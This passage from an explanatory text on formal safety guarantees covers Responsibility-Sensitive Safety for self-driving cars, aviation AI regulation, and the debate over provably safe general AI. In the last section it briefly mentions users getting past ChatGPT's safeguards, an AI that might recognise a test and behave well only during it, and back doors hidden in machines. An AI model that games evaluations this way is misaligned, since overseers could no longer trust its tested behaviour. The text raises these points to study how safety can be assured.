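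| 8. What has happened in operation? | A log of how often each assumption failed and what the system did then | "No accidents so far" |

The order of the questions matters because a poor answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, auditing a proof checker is of little use if it checked the wrong property.

For the first question, the reviewer should ask for the property exactly as the verifier or proof assistant received it, since a summary can sound much stronger. For example, Akbarzadeh and colleagues' theorem for networks of up to 2,000 subsystems counts a network as unsafe only if every subsystem is unsafe at once, which few readers of "the network is safe" would guess. If the property includes a probability, the reviewer should also ask whether it applies to one decision, one hour or the machine's whole life.

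A good way to test the fourth answer is to ask the developer to name a state just outside the proof's coverage and say what the system does there. For the cruise control that Teuber and colleagues verified, one such state is a gap of 101, where nobody has proved anything about the network. A developer who can't name such a state probably doesn't know where the coverage ends.

A weak answer often means the reviewer should accept a narrower claim instead of rejecting the work. For example, Bak and Tran's proof supports a claim about a version of ACAS Xu with rounded inputs, one range of speeds and intruders that fly straight, but not the broader claim that "ACAS Xu is safe".

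### A test case: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that comes with a proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. By their estimates, human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take roughly a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

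RSS instead limits what a car may do near other road users, however its software chooses among the permitted actions. The simplest rule concerns following another car. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The smallest safe distance is

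d = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, the same formula as in the train's shield. The last is the distance the front car covers while it brakes as hard as allowed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, so the following values are only an illustration. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 5 and B is 8 metres per second squared. Then

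d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

If the distance falls below d, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within ρ seconds and keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off until the distance is safe.

The condition "the distance is at least d" is not an inductive invariant, because the front car can break it by braking. The proof therefore uses induction over stretches of time. Each stretch begins at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car's response prevents a collision, and the stretch ends when the distance is safe again or, if the rear car had to stop, when it is allowed to set off. The next stretch therefore begins at a safe distance, and the guarantee has no time limit.

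### Not causing a crash and not being in one

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that a car that follows RSS never causes an accident. The guarantee doesn't cover every accident, as a passenger might expect it to, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it. They define cause through the rules: if the distance becomes unsafe and a car fails to respond properly, that car is responsible.

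They also prove that there are no accidents if all road users obey the rules and keep within the assumed limits, a situation they call "utopia". On a real road, where some drivers don't obey, only the weaker claim about responsibility remains. Estimating injuries requires a separate figure for crashes that other people cause, which the proof can't provide.

The assumptions deserve the most attention. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres instead of 25. In the worst case, the rear car, which kept exactly the required distance, hits it at about 7 metres per second. A larger B prevents this but requires longer gaps. To allow for a front car that stops instantly, the rear car has to stay 54 metres back, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such distances would prevent a normal flow of traffic. The safe distance also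 depends on the road surface. If rain reduces the rear car's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the distance grows from 29 to 40 metres.

The proof also holds only if b is smaller than B, a condition that the formula doesn't show. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second follows a lorry travelling at 15. The car's maker sets b to 8 because its brakes are excellent, while the lorry can brake at no more than 4. If the car responds instantly, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car would stop in a shorter distance than the lorry. But the car is faster at first, so the gap closes by about 3 metres before their speeds match.

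RSS has a clear rule for combining its local proofs. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each other vehicle and obeys the strictest one. In the single-lane case, this works because braking harder never violates any of the other limits. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the requirements could conflict, and the proof for each pair of vehicles would no longer be enough.

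The original proof is on paper. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a later proof, done in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars don't collide along the direction of travel. Its tools then turn the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Engineers can run this code in a simulator, use monitors to check whether the simulated cars match the model, and trace any counterexample back to the model.

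Evidence about the sensors remains statistical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to reach their target of one death per billion hours, because independent sensor systems back each other up. As a rough calculation, if each of two systems makes a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that one system meets its rate takes about 95,000 hours without an error. But if heavy rain or low sun makes 1% of one system's errors coincide with the other's, joint failures are about 300 times as frequent as the target allows. A reviewer should therefore ask first for evidence that the errors are independent.

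### Objections and later versions

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes the cars' motion mathematically but doesn't state its rules in a logic, so nobody can derive what follows from them. It proposes a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which could show things the distance formula can't, such as whether two duties conflict.

Another common objection is that the model is much simpler than driving. RSS includes pedestrians and blocked views, but its proofs then need limits on how pedestrians move, and a child who runs into the road may exceed them. Tighter limits make the guarantee more fragile, but looser ones force the car to drive very slowly past every pavement. The proof is still valid, but testing its assumptions on the road is as important as the mathematics.

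Researchers have since tried to close some of these gaps. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, cites work on safe swerving, uncertain perception, and fitting the parameters to recorded human driving. Fitted parameters make the assumptions more realistic on average, but they still don't cover a driver who brakes harder than anyone in the recordings.

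### What regulators accept as evidence

Aviation's strict software rules fit learned components badly. Existing standards such as DO-178 expect engineers to develop software from requirements, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data. For this reason, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls these standards insufficient for such systems. Most replacements are still proposals, drafts or guidance.

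| Document | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law | General requirements for high-risk AI systems |
| NPA 2025-07, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Proposal, not yet binding | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance, released for comment | Reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
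| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Development and assurance of aircraft equipment that contains machine learning |

EASA presents its proposal as a response to the AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). The same article says that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as still moving toward these domain-specific requirements.

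The industry standard has been delayed from June 2026, the publication date SAE International (2025) expected in August 2025, to 31 December 2026, the date now given on *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European working group that shares the task. The group also plans a separate report for June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. This matters because reinforcement learning produced many of the controllers in the earlier chapters. EASA has added the method to its guidance, but a developer can't yet point to a finished standard for it.

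Formal proof already has a limited role in this guidance. In EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace found that formal methods can provide evidence for some certification objectives, namely that a network is stable, is robust, and behaves as intended. They demonstrated this by using proofs and statistical techniques on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance, so the network doesn't control anything in flight.

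Those objectives concern only the network. The ACAS Xu networks passed many checks of that kind and still steered simulated aircraft into near-collisions. The bearing project therefore doesn't show how much weight EASA would give to an inductive proof for a whole closed loop.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can fully satisfy the standard and still crash because its software made a bad decision. Compliance therefore addresses part of the seventh question, about tools and equipment, but not the first.

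### Can such guarantees extend to general AI?

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems that write software, design molecules or run infrastructure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
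- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

For the crosswind car, these are the plant model, the statement that the car stays on the road, and the tools that prove it. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, as a shield does.

The case for this approach starts with the limits of testing. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Adversaries search for inputs that testers missed, and a capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Tegmark goes further in *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that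 building artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool ruled out certain internal faults but couldn't guarantee the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

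Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that it never makes anything harmful. Predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody could measure the body's starting state either. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

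Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers that the model used in a safety proof must be cautious but need not be exact. One can show that a machine doesn't overheat by proving that its temperature stays below 50 degrees, without calculating the precise temperature. Similarly, one could show that a virus can't infect anyone by proving that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond present abilities, but it is a far smaller task than the one Dickson describes.

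The crosswind proof uses the same method, allowing any wind within set limits. It works there because someone can measure the wind and choose a limit wide enough to cover the real wind but narrow enough to be useful. It is much harder to set such a limit on a person's reaction to a persuasive message. If the model allows any reaction, hardly any message will pass. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for systems that science already describes well, such as power grids and supply chains.

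Dalrymple and colleagues also give two more general replies. First, they argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and stating them in a world model at least lets others check them. This is right, and a strong reason to write such models even if no proof follows. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover all of them.

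They also suggest allowing for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a system makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million. The guarantee then holds for an hour with probability at least 96%, but for a day the bound is only 42%. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations that worry people most.

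### Choosing what to prove

The specification may be an even greater obstacle than the model. One commenter on Dickson's essay asks how to state that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet. The program can trigger such a bug while behaving normally, so a specification that rules out the harm would have to describe every way ordinary behaviour might damage something else.

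Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, responds that engineers can design systems to be provably safe rather than prove safety for arbitrary ones. For example, a DNA machine could refuse to make any sequence that is not on an approved list. Proving this is realistic because the proof concerns only the machine and the list. It would not show that the machine never makes anything harmful, since biologists must still decide what belongs on the list. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that biology is ready for stronger claims, given how much of human DNA and RNA nobody understands. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

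Omohundro also argues that if a system is safe, Gödel's completeness theorem ensures that a proof of its safety exists. Under this theorem, whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The theorem therefore helps only if we already have axioms that describe the system and its surroundings well enough, and whether we do is the point in dispute.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces limits in principle, partly because even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. That result alone doesn't show that verification is impractical. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the best tool settled 94% of the problems in the 2026 competition.

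Dickson's last objection is that a buyer may not be able to tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a hidden defect or a back door, and a chatbot's users can't inspect the computer it runs on. Ammann's side has largely accepted this objection. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann lists it among the open problems and looks to cryptography and supply-chain security for help.

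The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme has also moved £18 million away from training AI for the task because many of the necessary abilities seemed likely to arrive anyway, according to ARIA (2025), the agency that funds it. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models of the world, and the large machine-written proofs of 2026 fit the first half of that prediction. The programme's first target is now cybersecurity, where much of what the model has to describe is itself software.
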